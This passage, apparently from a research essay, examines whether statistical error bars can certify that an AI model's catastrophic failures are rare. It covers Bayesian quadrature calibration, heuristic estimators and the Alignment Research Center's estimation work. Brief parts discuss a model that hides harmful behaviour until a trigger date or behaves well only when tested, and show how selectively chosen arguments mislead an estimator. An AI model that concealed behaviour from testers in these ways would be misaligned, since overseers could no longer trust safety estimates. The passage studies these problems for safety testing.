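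When the kernel is built from other models' scores, the prior can't represent a kind of failure that no earlier model had, which may be what a safety tester most wants to find. If every earlier model passed a question, the prior mean and variance for failure on that question are both 0, so the prior treats a pass by the new model as certain. Huang and colleagues report that using earlier models that behave differently from the new one can make the error up to 100 times as large, so they select models with similar results and give no estimate when there are fewer than three in the new model's group.

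Scores that are always 0 or 1 don't suit a Gaussian process, which also gives probability to values below 0 and above 1. Rasmussen and Ghahramani sometimes got negative estimates of a quantity that can't be negative. Huang and colleagues kept the Gaussian process because it gives exact formulas. They also tried a version designed for 0-or-1 scores, which requires approximations. On one benchmark, its error was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the Gaussian version that used other models' scores.

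None of these results comes close to the accuracy needed for rare failures. An error of 0.2 percentage points, among the best in Huang and colleagues' tests, is 2,000 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in a million. Sharp jumps between 0 and 1 also violate the smoothness assumptions behind the fast convergence rates.

If every tested prompt scores 0, the fitted σ is also 0, and the error bar shrinks to a single point, as the textbook interval does. With random sampling, the tester can use the 3/n rule in this case. In Bayesian quadrature, the tester has to set σ by judgement, and the width of the error bar is proportional to σ.

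## Are Bayesian quadrature's error bars trustworthy?

A 95% interval from Bayesian quadrature follows correctly from its prior, but a tester also needs to know how often such intervals contain the true mean. If the function and the points are both fixed, this coverage is either 0% or 100%, so we have to vary at least one of them.

### Calibration against a prior

Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, vary the function. For Bayesian quadrature, their test works like this:

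- Draw a function at random from the prior, and calculate its true mean and its scores at the tested points.
- Run the method on the scores, and note how much of the resulting probability lies below the true mean.
- Repeat many times, and check whether these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If they are, 95% intervals contain the true mean for 95% of the functions. Cockayne and colleagues call this strong calibration.

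Bayesian quadrature with a fixed kernel passes the test automatically, because its posterior is by definition the distribution of the true mean among functions drawn from the prior that match the observed scores. The test can therefore reveal a bug or a poor approximation, but it can't show that the prior suits the model being evaluated. A method that ignores the scores and always returns the prior also passes, so a calibrated method can still give inaccurate estimates.

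A method passes a weaker test, called weak calibration, if its output, averaged over many simulated cases, matches the prior. Cockayne and colleagues show that a bad method can pass this test. In their example, an unknown number has a standard normal prior, and we measure it with standard normal noise. A method that flips the sign of the measurement before applying Bayes' rule is weakly calibrated, but its 95% intervals contain the true number only 62% of the time.

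They also tried both tests on five probabilistic methods for solving differential equations, most of them based on Gaussian processes. The methods had to predict predator and prey populations for 100 random versions of the equations, which did not come from the methods' own Gaussian process priors. The data clearly contradicted strong calibration in nine of the ten combinations of method and population. Some methods were overconfident and others too cautious, but all passed the weak test. Cockayne and colleagues used only one group of settings per method, so the results don't show which method is best.

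### How overconfident can a fitted prior become?

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation* (Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps one function fixed and studies how the standard score, the actual error divided by the stated standard deviation, changes as the number of points grows. If the score grows without limit, every credible interval eventually excludes the true mean, however high its stated probability.

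They fit the scale σ by maximum likelihood, as we did for x². If f has a finite size under the kernel, a short argument limits the overconfidence:

- The posterior mean is the smallest function that passes through all the observed scores, so it is no larger than f.
- The fitted σ equals the size of the posterior mean divided by √n.
- The error is at most the size of f times the standard deviation for σ = 1, while the stated standard deviation is the fitted σ times that same number.

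The standard score is therefore at most √n times the ratio of the two sizes. This ratio does not grow as we add points, so the standard score grows no faster than √n.

The same limit holds, apart from logarithmic factors, for many functions that are rougher than the kernel assumes. Suppose f has d inputs and only β derivatives, but the kernel suits functions with α derivatives. If σ is fixed in advance, the standard score can grow as fast as n^((α−β)/d). With one input, α = 4 and β = 2, using 100 times as many points could make the score 10,000 times as large. If σ is fitted instead, the increase could be only about 10 times, because a rough function changes more between neighbouring points, which raises the fitted σ.

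When a function is much smoother than typical draws from the prior, the intervals are too wide. For x² with the Brownian prior, the stated standard deviation is six times the actual error with ten points and 63 times with 1,000.

In experiments on six functions with up to 256 points, Karvonen and colleagues saw clear overconfidence only for the two roughest, and it grew more slowly than √n. Their theory does not cover fitting the length scale ℓ, which most users also do. It describes what happens as n grows, so a tester can't use it to judge whether an interval from 50 points is reliable.

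A language model can also get different scores for the same prompt on different runs. *Scalable Bayesian Quadrature via Operator-Adapted Features* (2026) gives conditions for correct coverage when scores are noisy. The stated standard deviation has to match the effect of the noise, and the error from the untested inputs has to be negligible in comparison. A tester can estimate the noise by repeating prompts, but the second condition is again an assumption about f.

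### Coverage in experiments

Briol and colleagues measured coverage by keeping the function fixed and redrawing the points. They used exp(sin²(Cx) − x²) for x between −5 and 5, with an easy version (C = 5) and a hard one (C = 20) that oscillates four times as fast. They drew 500 sets of random points for the one-input function and 150 for a three-input version, enough to measure a coverage of 95% to within about 2 and 3.5 percentage points respectively.

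With enough points, the intervals were too wide for the easy function and about right for the hard one. With few points, they were overconfident. Briol and colleagues explain that maximum likelihood favours a long length scale until there are enough scores to rule it out, so the fitted model treats f as smoother than it is. They averaged over the kernel's amplitude, σ², and coverage was generally worse when they fitted it instead. Overconfidence with few points is a problem for Bayesian quadrature, which is mainly used for functions that are impractical to evaluate at many points.

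They also applied the method to a computer model of an oil field, where a single run can take hours. They estimated nine averages and compared them with the results of a much longer computation. The Bayesian intervals were sensible for six averages and overconfident for three. Intervals based on the central limit theorem, the usual alternative, were overconfident for eight of the nine. The sampled points were not independent, which makes these intervals harder to get right.

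More recent studies test Gaussian processes and other Bayesian methods on related problems. *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a simulation of predictions from a regression with 20 coefficients. Coverage of the 90% intervals never reached 90%, and fell to about 50% as the centre of the prior moved away from zero.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference for Nonlinear Conservation Laws* (2026) reports coverage on 200 random problems in which a Gaussian process reconstructed the sources in a physical system. Even though the scale was set so that the squared standard scores averaged 1, intervals with a high stated probability, which safety testers mostly need, were slightly too narrow. Those with a low stated probability were slightly too wide. Both errors arose because large errors were more common than a normal distribution allows.

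Severe miscalibration is easy to detect. *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets* (2026) presents a test that needs only the intervals and the true values, and 20 simulated cases can be enough to reveal a large discrepancy. Checking high confidence levels takes far more cases. For 99.9% intervals, the 3/n rule requires about 3,000 without a miss.

### A spike between the points

For safety, the worst error is to miss a rare input that causes great harm. Suppose f(x), the harm the model does on input x, equals x² except on an interval of width 0.001 between two of the ten tested points, where it is higher by 1,000. This spike raises the true mean from 0.333 to 1.333.

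None of the ten scores changes, so the estimate is still 0.335 and its stated standard deviation 0.0105. The error is now about 95 standard deviations. An error this large has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁹⁰⁰ under the fitted normal distribution, and below 1 in 10¹⁵ even under the wider Student-t distribution.

The table compares this with ten random points.

| Method and outcome | Estimate | 95% interval |
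|---|---|---|
| Bayesian quadrature, spike between the points | 0.335 | 0.314 to 0.356 |
| Bayesian quadrature, one point inside the spike | 100.3 | 20 to 180 |
| Random sampling, typical draw that misses the spike | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.52 |
| Random sampling, one point inside the spike | 100.3 | −96 to 296 |
| Random sampling, spike missed, using a known maximum of 1,001 | 0.33 | 0 to 430 |
| True mean | 1.333 | |

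Ten random points miss the spike 99% of the time, and the textbook interval then excludes the true mean as well. Evenly spaced points are better than random ones at finding a spike of known width. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, one always lands in a spike of width 0.001, while 1,000 random points all miss it 37% of the time.

Random sampling has an advantage if the tester knows a maximum for f. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a valid 95% range of 0 to 430, whatever the shape of f. This range is far too wide for most purposes, but it shows that ten runs can't rule out serious harm. With ten fixed points and the same maximum, the tester could be certain only that the mean lies between about 0 and 1,001.

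### Can a better prior or more checks help?

Estimating the scale from the scores protects against a function that is rough everywhere, because the roughness then shows at the tested points, but not against a spike that every tested point misses. Karvonen and colleagues mention that multiplying σ by √n would keep the standard score from growing without limit, though they doubt that this has a statistical justification. In our example, it would increase the standard deviation to 0.033, and the true mean would still be 30 standard deviations from the estimate. Even when a point lands in the spike, the interval of 20 to 180 is entirely above the true mean.

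A more flexible prior can let f vary more in some places than in others. Cockayne and colleagues give an example in which functions vary twice as much at x = 1 as at x = 0. A single fitted σ falls between the two scales, so the error bars on predictions tend to be too wide near 0 and too narrow near 1. A kernel whose scale depends on x would fix this if the tester knows roughly how the scale changes or has enough points to estimate it.

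The prior can also include spikes explicitly. Suppose we give a 1% probability to a hidden spike that adds 1 to the mean. The standard deviation rises to about 0.1, nearly ten times as large as before. A 95% interval can still exclude the spike, but a 99.9% interval has to extend to about 1.34. Both figures depend almost entirely on the 1%, which the scores can hardly change. If the spike is equally likely to be anywhere, ten points that miss it lower its probability only to 0.99%. Ord and colleagues had the same difficulty with the probability of a flawed argument.

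Held-out checks compare the method's predictions with scores it has not used. In the regression simulation in *Position*, widening the intervals to fit an additional dataset brought coverage back to the intended level. This adjustment assumes that the additional cases resemble the ones the intervals will later cover. Briol and colleagues decided against cross-validation, which holds out part of the existing data, because it works poorly when there are few points to divide.

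*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) uses cross-validation. It keeps the Gaussian process's predictions, but replaces the normal distribution around them with one fitted to the errors on held-out points. The aim is correct coverage for f(x), averaged over inputs x, rather than correct coverage for the mean of f. In the spike example, a method could predict f perfectly on 99.9% of inputs and still be wrong about the mean by 1. A check on 100 random held-out inputs would miss the spike 90% of the time.

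Of these remedies, only placing points where the tester suspects a failure could find the spike with few runs. Mahsereci and Karvonen distinguish methods that use the scores directly to choose the next point from those that do not. With a fixed kernel, the usual rule of choosing points to reduce the posterior variance ignores the scores, so finding a high score would not lead to more tests nearby.

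One alternative is to model f as the square of a Gaussian process g, which also rules out negative values. A small change δ in g changes f by about 2gδ, so the uncertainty about f is greatest where f is large, and the method places more points there. This assumes that high scores lie near other high scores, which is reasonable if harm increases gradually towards its peak. But our spike has vertical sides, so scores don't rise as we approach it.

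Some failures give a warning. An engineer may count a design as failing when a simulated load exceeds a limit, and loads just below the limit show where to look. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) derives credible intervals for failure probabilities from a Gaussian process fitted to such a simulation. The intervals' stated probability holds only if the simulation behaves like a draw from that process. For a language model, a tester could record the probability of a harmful response instead of whether one occurred, and look for prompts where that probability starts to rise. This would not help with Hilton's model that waits for 2032, because its behaviour need not change until the condition is met.

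## Can a heuristic estimator report its own uncertainty?

Bayesian quadrature takes its error bar from a prior over functions. A heuristic estimator has no such prior, but it is meant to estimate any mathematical expression, including its own squared error. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what rules an estimator should follow when it estimates its own errors.

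They begin with a case where an informal error bar seems easy to give. About one number in a billion is prime near e^N when N is a billion, so a stretch of a trillion numbers there should contain about 1,000 primes. They are confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, unless the primes have some undiscovered regularity. If each number were prime independently of the others, a 95% range would be only about 940 to 1,060. Their range is far wider than that, and they give no rule for how wide it should be.

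### Unpredictable errors

G(Y | Π) denotes the estimate of Y that an estimator returns given a set of arguments Π. The paper's main principle is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we know our estimate is probably too low, we should raise it until we no longer know this.

The running example is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit seems equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 times the average of 4.5, or 90. A proof that √101 begins 10.049875 shows that its sixth digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the sixth digit of √102 is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

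The paper turns the principle into two properties. Iterated estimation requires that, whenever Π′ is part of Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

So before the estimator receives the proof about √101, its prediction of its later estimate must be 90. The proof will raise the estimate to 90.5, but the estimator has no basis for predicting a rise rather than a fall.

Error orthogonality requires that, for any expressions X and Y and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

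G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is another estimate that uses only parts of Π. If the estimate of their product were positive, the error would tend to be high when the other estimate was high, so adding a small multiple of the other estimate would improve the estimate of Y. The restriction to parts of Π is needed because an estimator that also has the proof about √101 can predict that the original estimate of 90 is too low by 0.5.

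### An error bar for the digits

Let c be the number that the estimator returns for Y. Its squared error is (Y − c)² = Y² − 2cY + c². In 2022, Christiano and colleagues had already required an estimator to be linear, so that the estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and to return the right value for a constant. These two requirements give

G((Y − c)² | Π) = G(Y² | Π) − 2c² + c² = G(Y² | Π) − G(Y | Π)².

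This has the same form as the usual formula for variance, and its square root would serve as a standard deviation. The 2024 paper defines a "subjective covariance" between two expressions in the same way, but doesn't use it to calculate an error bar for the digits.

Squaring the sum Y of twenty digits gives 400 products. Of these, 380 multiply two different digits, and if the digits are independent, each such product averages 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. The other 20 multiply a digit by itself, and the average square of a digit is 28.5. The estimate of Y² is therefore 380 × 20.25 + 20 × 28.5 = 8,265. Subtracting the square of the estimated sum, 90² = 8,100, leaves a variance of 165 and a standard deviation of 12.8. The true sum is 12 below the estimate, slightly less than one standard deviation.

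An estimator could get even this simple calculation wrong. If it presumed independence for all 400 products, even though 20 of them are squares, it would get 400 × 20.25 = 8,100. It would then calculate a variance of zero and report that 90 was exactly right.

The standard deviation of 12.8 also covers only chance variation in the digits. The same reasoning gives an estimate of 90 with a standard deviation of 12.8 for the twenty whole numbers that start at 100 trillion. But the square root of 100 trillion is exactly 10 million, and the root rises by only about 0.00000005 from each whole number to the next. All twenty of the sixth digits are therefore 0, and the true sum is seven standard deviations below the estimate. Giving the estimator this argument would correct both the estimate and the error bar, but a heuristic estimator uses only the arguments it is given, and somebody has to find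 them first.

### Rules that a trick can satisfy

An estimator can satisfy iterated estimation even if its estimates are bad. It could check whether an expression is one of its own later estimates of Y and, if so, return its current estimate of Y, without improving any other estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues want the property to follow from how the estimator treats expressions in general. They leave open whether this trick would still work for an estimator that is also linear and respects proofs, meaning that it never contradicts a bound that one of its arguments proves.

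The properties are also awkward to use when searching for a good estimator. Even their simplest consequences involve the estimator's own code, so a designer can't use them to work out what the answer to a simple question should be.

The paper therefore tries a version that an outsider could check, by averaging over a distribution of problems. An estimator is X-accurate if

E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0,

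where X is something easy to compute about each problem. If X is the constant 1, this means that the estimates are right on average. An estimator is self-accurate if the condition holds with its own estimate as X, and multiaccurate if it holds for every X in some set. For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard normal numbers. The estimate 3b is right on average and self-accurate, but it is not a-accurate, because adding 2a would improve it.

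An estimator is X-accurate if adding a multiple of X to its estimates can't reduce their mean squared error. Linear regression achieves this for any list of predictors, so it looks like a natural way to merge several heuristic estimates into one. To use it, we need to know how the estimates are correlated over the distribution of problems.

### Products of normal variables

Those correlations can be very hard to calculate. The paper's first test is the mean of a product of n jointly normal variables, each with mean zero. An exact formula, known since 1918, takes every way of splitting the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs in each, and adds up the products. Four variables can be paired in three ways, but 20 can be paired in about 655 million ways and 40 in more than 10²³.

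A heuristic estimate can sum just a subset of the pairings. For example, if we split the n variables into groups of four and allow pairs only within a group, we can include 3^(n/4) pairings by multiplying n/4 short sums. To merge two such estimates by regression, we need the correlation between them, which depends on how many pairings they share when the covariances are independent standard normal numbers. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that counting the shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They prove this by turning a logic formula into two sets of pairings that share exactly one pairing for each way of making the formula true.

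The proof covers only linear merges, but the paper conjectures that no efficient method of any kind can merge such estimates accurately. Drawing random pairings from one set and checking how many belong to the other gives an approximate merge. However, this can take extremely long when the two estimates are nearly the same, and it reintroduces random sampling.

### Negative estimates and negative variances

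In the second test, regression is easy but gives impossible answers. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the result of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products for all possible choices. A 3 × 3 table has six such products. The paper considers three estimates, which for a 3 × 3 table are:

- row-sum: 6/27 times the product of the three row totals, which ignores the rule against sharing a column
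- column-sum: the same with column totals, which ignores the rule against sharing a row
- matrix-sum: 6/729 times the cube of the grand total, which ignores both rules

If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, the regression is 0.872 times the sum of the first two estimates, minus 0.298 times the third. The table shows the results for two simple cases.

| 3 × 3 table | Row-sum | Column-sum | Matrix-sum | Merged by regression | True permanent |
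|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry is 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.7 | 6 |
| One entry is 1, the rest are 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0082 | −0.0025 | 0 |

In the first case, all three estimates are exactly right, but the merged estimate is 45% too high. In the second, the merged estimate is negative, although a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. The merged estimate is still negative if the zeros are changed to 0.001, which makes every entry positive.

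Multiplying the row-sum and column-sum estimates and dividing by the matrix-sum estimate gives the right answer in both cases. This merge has a sensible justification and is never negative for tables like these. But the paper identifies no natural distribution over which it is right on average, so it fails the paper's test of accuracy. Partly for this reason, and partly because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary, the paper concludes that accuracy is the wrong requirement. It still maintains that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable in some formal sense, but it has no satisfactory definition of that sense.

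A self-reported error bar could fail in the same way. If the estimate of Y² were less than the square of the estimate of Y, the estimated variance would be negative, so there would be no standard deviation to report. Christiano and colleagues' 2022 estimator for logic circuits often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. When Y must be 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, so an estimate of 1.2 for both gives a variance of 1.2 − 1.44 = −0.24.

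An estimator that respects proofs could avoid negative variance estimates, since proving that a square is never negative is trivial. Neyman has an algorithm for circuits that is linear and respects proofs, but its estimates change when it is given an extra argument with no useful information. A variance estimate that isn't negative can still be much too small, like the zero in the digit example.

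### Selected arguments

More arguments usually make an estimate more accurate, but not always. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum A + B + C in which each term is 1 or −1 and nothing more is known, so the estimate is 0. A valid proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, as they are in a quarter of cases, the true sum is −1 and the proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Averaged over all cases, the proof still lowers the squared error from 3 to 2.

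That average assumes that nobody chose which term to reveal. The next table shows the digit example when somebody does choose. The standard deviations are calculated as before, with a variance of 8.25 for each digit still unknown.

| Proofs supplied | Estimate | Standard deviation | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 12.8 | 12 |
| √101 only | 90.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The nine digits that are 5 or more | 109.5 | 9.5 | 31.5 |
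| The eleven digits that are 4 or less | 58.5 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who reveals only the high digits more than doubles the error while shrinking the error bar by a quarter. Every argument they supply is a correct proof, so checking them one by one would find nothing wrong. A developer who wanted a low failure rate could likewise look only for relations inside a model that make failure less likely.

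We can correct the estimate if we know how the arguments were selected. If we learn that the nine proofs cover every digit of 5 or more, the other eleven digits must lie between 0 and 4, and we expect them to average 2. The estimate becomes 60 + 22 = 82, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and the true sum is less than one standard deviation away.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues are unsure whether the estimator should be required to detect such a selection. If not, users need a separate measure of an argument's quality. One candidate, surprise accounting, counts every computation an argument presents against it, which favours short explanations over long lists of computed terms. This would help in a search for good arguments, but an estimator given a bad argument would still produce a misleading estimate.

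A stricter standard is that once an estimator has a good argument, misleading ones should barely change its estimate. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator for which a formal version of the twin prime argument, for example, keeps the estimate close to the usual value whatever other arguments someone adds. How close depends on the problem. For SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, they consider the probability that at least one 256-bit input gives all zeros. Treating the outputs as random and independent gives an estimate of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They say it is easy to find arguments that shift this estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, while one that shifted it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in codebreaking. This works as an informal error bar, but it relies on many years of failed attempts to break the function, and nobody has made a comparable effort to overturn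 an estimate for a newly trained network.

### Does a small change mean a small error?

People often judge an approximation by how much it changes when they refine it. With cumulant propagation, refining it means raising K, the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. Wu and colleagues treat K as an adjustable setting in their experiments, so it is easy to compare several values.

The small network from earlier gives some support for this, because each change in its estimated mean output was a fair guide to the error of the previous estimate. The true value was 0.167. Using only means and variances gave 0.238, an error of 0.071, and including the exact covariance changed the estimate by 0.085, to 0.153. That left an error of 0.014, and including the third cumulant changed the estimate by 0.012, to 0.165.

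Even for an ideal estimator, the change from the old estimate to the new one indicates only how much error was removed, not how much remains. Error orthogonality implies that the expected squared error of the old estimate equals the expected squared change plus the expected squared error of the new one. If we learn ten of the twenty digits, the old variance of 165 splits into 82.5 for the change and 82.5 for the remaining error. To say anything about the remaining error from the change, we have to assume that later corrections will keep getting smaller.

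The difference between successive orders of approximation can fail completely as a measure of error. Suppose a neuron's input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean output after ReLU is 0.5. Treating the input as normal with the same mean and variance gives 0.399. Including the third cumulant doesn't change this estimate, because the third cumulant of a symmetric distribution is zero. The difference between the two estimates is therefore zero, although both are about 20% too low. Including the fourth cumulant raises the estimate to 0.432.

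The agreement can last much longer. Suppose nine quantities are independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and a tenth is their product. Any nine of the ten are independent, but the product of all ten is always 1. An algorithm that tracks relations among up to K of them estimates the mean of this product as 0 for every K from 1 to 9, then as 1 at K = 10. If a model acts only when ten conditions combine in this way, the estimate of its behaviour would look perfectly stable as K increased to 9.

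For rare events, the changes between successive estimates may at least show that an estimate is unreliable. The small network's second-layer input exceeds 3 with a probability of 63 in a million. The normal approximation gave 0.05 in a million, the first correction raised this to 1.4, and the next corrections raise it to about 14. The changes are growing, so a tester would know not to trust the last figure, but the last change of 13 in a million is much smaller than the remaining error of 49 in a million.

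Adding more orders doesn't always solve the problem. A comment under Eric's *ARC progress update*, the forum version of *Competing with sampling*, points out that many of the series involved are asymptotic and never converge. One example is a textbook series for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3. Its corrections shrink until the fourth, which is 1.6% of the first estimate, but later grow, and the fifteenth is 30 times the first estimate. For this series, a theorem guarantees that the true value lies between successive sums, so the last correction is a valid error bar. Cumulant propagation has no such guarantee in general, as the neuron with two identical wrong estimates shows.

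Comparing orders also can't reveal a fault that they all share. Wu and colleagues found that the basic form of their algorithm had too large an error because of how it handled cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, so they changed the calculation at the activation function. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, such details were essential for a low error, and the researchers discovered them only because they were trying to beat random sampling.

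### An error figure for random products

The method in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) produces an error figure as part of the calculation. It estimates averages, over inputs x, of products F(c₁, x) × … × F(cₖ, x), where the numbers c₁ to cₖ are drawn at random and then fixed. One example is the share of inputs for which all the neurons in a single random layer are active.

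The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product g after each step to keep it from becoming too complicated. Only the average of g times f matters, where f is the product of the remaining factors. Because the distribution of f is known, the method can choose which parts of g to drop. We can treat both functions as vectors and split g into components gᵢ along the eigenvectors of E[ffᵀ], the matrix of average products of pairs of entries of f. If λᵢ is the eigenvalue for component i, dropping some components causes a mean squared error equal to the sum of λᵢgᵢ² over the dropped ones. This is at most the largest dropped eigenvalue times the squared length of g. If g has length 1 and that eigenvalue is 0.0001, the root-mean-square error from this step is at most 0.01.

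Unlike the change between two orders, this figure limits the remaining error, and calculating it doesn't require the true answer. But it is an average over random values of the remaining factors, so a particular product could have a much larger error. It also requires knowing the distribution of f. The later layers of a trained network aren't random draws from a known distribution, because training has adjusted them to work with the earlier ones. The centre hopes, speculatively, to treat trained networks as random instances of a more complex design. So far, its methods roughly match or beat random sampling on most of the random problems it has tried, but are further behind on permanents.

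### A former researcher's doubts

Some critics doubt that estimates of this kind will be good enough for an error bar to matter. David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its main plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he reports that the staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, and he puts the chance much lower.

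Matolcsi's main worry was what he called empirical regularities. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of facts about the world, and no analysis of its weights can explain those facts. Any explanation therefore has to include some unexplained assumptions. But if one of them is that the model behaves nicely whenever a test calls for it, the explanation is useless for safety. He saw no way to decide which assumptions to allow. He also feared that an automated search would use up its compute on unimportant facts and never reach the ones that could reveal deception. An estimate based on such an explanation would be missing the argument that mattered, and a variance calculated from the same explanation would not reveal the gap.

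In a companion post, Matolcsi applies this to rare failures, using the example of a model that behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. As with the catastrophe detector's three conditions, an estimate that assumes these properties are independent could be far too low if they are correlated. But here the correlation would be a fact about users, so it may not be detectable from the weights. He reports the centre's answer that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model itself "knows" about such correlations, and says that he never understood what this meant during his year there.

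He adds that, at the time, the only experimental method based on these ideas had done worse than importance sampling. Both did beat plain random sampling. Hilton, who presented those experiments, still considers methods that use the model's internals more promising than ones that use only its outputs.

The centre's replies concede some points and reject others. One researcher there said that one of the objections that worried them most was that very small estimates could get "lost in the noise". In a 2026 reply, someone who had since returned to the centre says that the plan has changed. The centre now aims to explain everything a network computes, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about the data. So it would have to predict from the weights how much less often a chess model wins after losing its queen, instead of treating the value of a queen as given. *A Mike's-Eye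 View of ARC's Research* likewise says that much of what is now central to the programme does not appear in Matolcsi's posts.

The reply also describes a new kind of estimator that takes a computing budget as an extra input. With a single explanation about as long as the network's list of weights, it should answer typical questions about the network accurately, using longer computation to make up for details the explanation leaves out. A very specific question may need extra advice, roughly as long as the question itself. The new estimator makes the programme easier to test, because anyone can compare its estimates with random sampling on questions where sampling works. It does not give an error bar for a single answer, and estimating the probability of one particular catastrophe may well require the extra advice.

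## What does accuracy on other networks say about this one?

If an estimator can't reliably report its own error, a tester can look at how large its errors have been on other networks. The matching sampling principle, which is ARC's name for its conjecture that deductive estimators can be as accurate as random sampling, is about this kind of average. Write M(c, x) for the model's output on context c and input x, and G(c) for the estimate of its mean over x. In the time that N runs of the model take, up to a constant factor, the estimator has to achieve

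average over c of (G(c) − mean of M(c, x))² ≤ (1/N) × average over c of the variance of M(c, x).

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of N random runs. The condition doesn't limit the error for any single context.

In one of ARC's test cases, the context is the complete list of a network's weights, drawn at random, so the average is over networks. We know more about this case than about the others.

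### Random networks

Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about multilayer perceptrons with n neurons in every layer, a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent, normally distributed weights. For these networks, cumulant propagation achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes about as long, because it needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each. Storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time to order n/ε² if ε² is at most of order 1/n². For wide enough networks, this is about n times faster than sampling.

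Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. To find the true mean outputs, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256 with two hidden layers, sampling would need about 1,000 times as many operations as the best versions of the algorithm to get the same squared error. With four hidden layers, it would need between 10 and 100 times as many. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm's squared error grows with depth as fast as L^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order tracked. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

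These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the current code does relatively worse, although it still beats sampling with two hidden layers.

Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, by replacing the last ReLU in a network with four hidden layers with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3. The algorithm used as many operations as running the network on 5,695 random inputs, which is too few to measure probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Its relative error stayed under 30% down to probabilities of about 2 in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. It beat all the simpler methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. In our two-neuron network, a correction of the same order left the estimate 45 times too low, so good results on wide random networks don't carry over to every network.

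### From an average to an error bar

The weights of a random network are drawn at random, so an error bar for its estimate can describe a real frequency. By Markov's inequality, at most 1 in k² networks has an error more than k times the root-mean-square error. Setting k = √20 gives an error bar of about 4.5 times the root-mean-square error, which covers at least 95% of networks.

| Share of networks covered | Multiple of the root-mean-square error, by Markov's inequality | Multiple if errors followed a bell curve |
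|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | 32 | 3.3 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000 | 4.9 |

If an estimator is as accurate, on average, as N random runs, Markov's inequality gives it a 95% error bar about 2.3 times as wide as the usual one for N runs. The usual width may be too narrow because nobody has shown that a deductive estimator's errors follow a bell curve, as sampling errors approximately do.

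The calculation also needs a figure for the root-mean-square error, which has to come from experiments because the theorem leaves the constant factors unspecified. Wu and colleagues' main comparison used five random networks for each configuration. Suppose 1 network in 100 had a squared error 1,000 times the usual one. A sample of five would include no such network 95% of the time, and the true average squared error would then be 11 times the measured one. Each network has 256 outputs, which gives 1,280 errors to average, but outputs of the same network share all their hidden layers, so they may all have large errors at once. Testing more networks would settle this, and random networks are easy to produce.

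For rare events the error bar is weaker. A relative error of 30% becomes 134% after multiplying by about 4.5, so the 95% range extends down to zero and up to more than twice the estimate. The error bar is also hard to apply, because Wu and colleagues grouped their results by true probability, and a tester with a new network knows only the estimate. An estimate of 1 in a million could come from a network whose true probability is far higher, and the 30% figure does not measure how often that happens.

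### Training selects the weights

The theorem averages over independent random weights, but training changes the weights to make the network do something. To see how much this can matter, suppose someone draws N random networks and keeps the one with the largest estimation error. Its squared error is at most the sum of all N squared errors, so on average it is at most N times the usual value. The multiple for a 95% error bar rises from √20 to √(20N), which is about 4,500 for a million networks. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so the same reasoning gives no useful limit if training could have picked any of them.

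Training selects for good performance, not large estimation errors, so the real errors are probably much smaller than this worst case. But there is a specific reason to expect training to increase them. Suppose an estimator ignores one small term for each of the 65,536 ordered pairs of neurons in a layer of 256. If the terms have random signs, their sum is typically about 256 times the size of one term, but if training gives them all the same sign because together they help with the task, the sum is 65,536 times that size.

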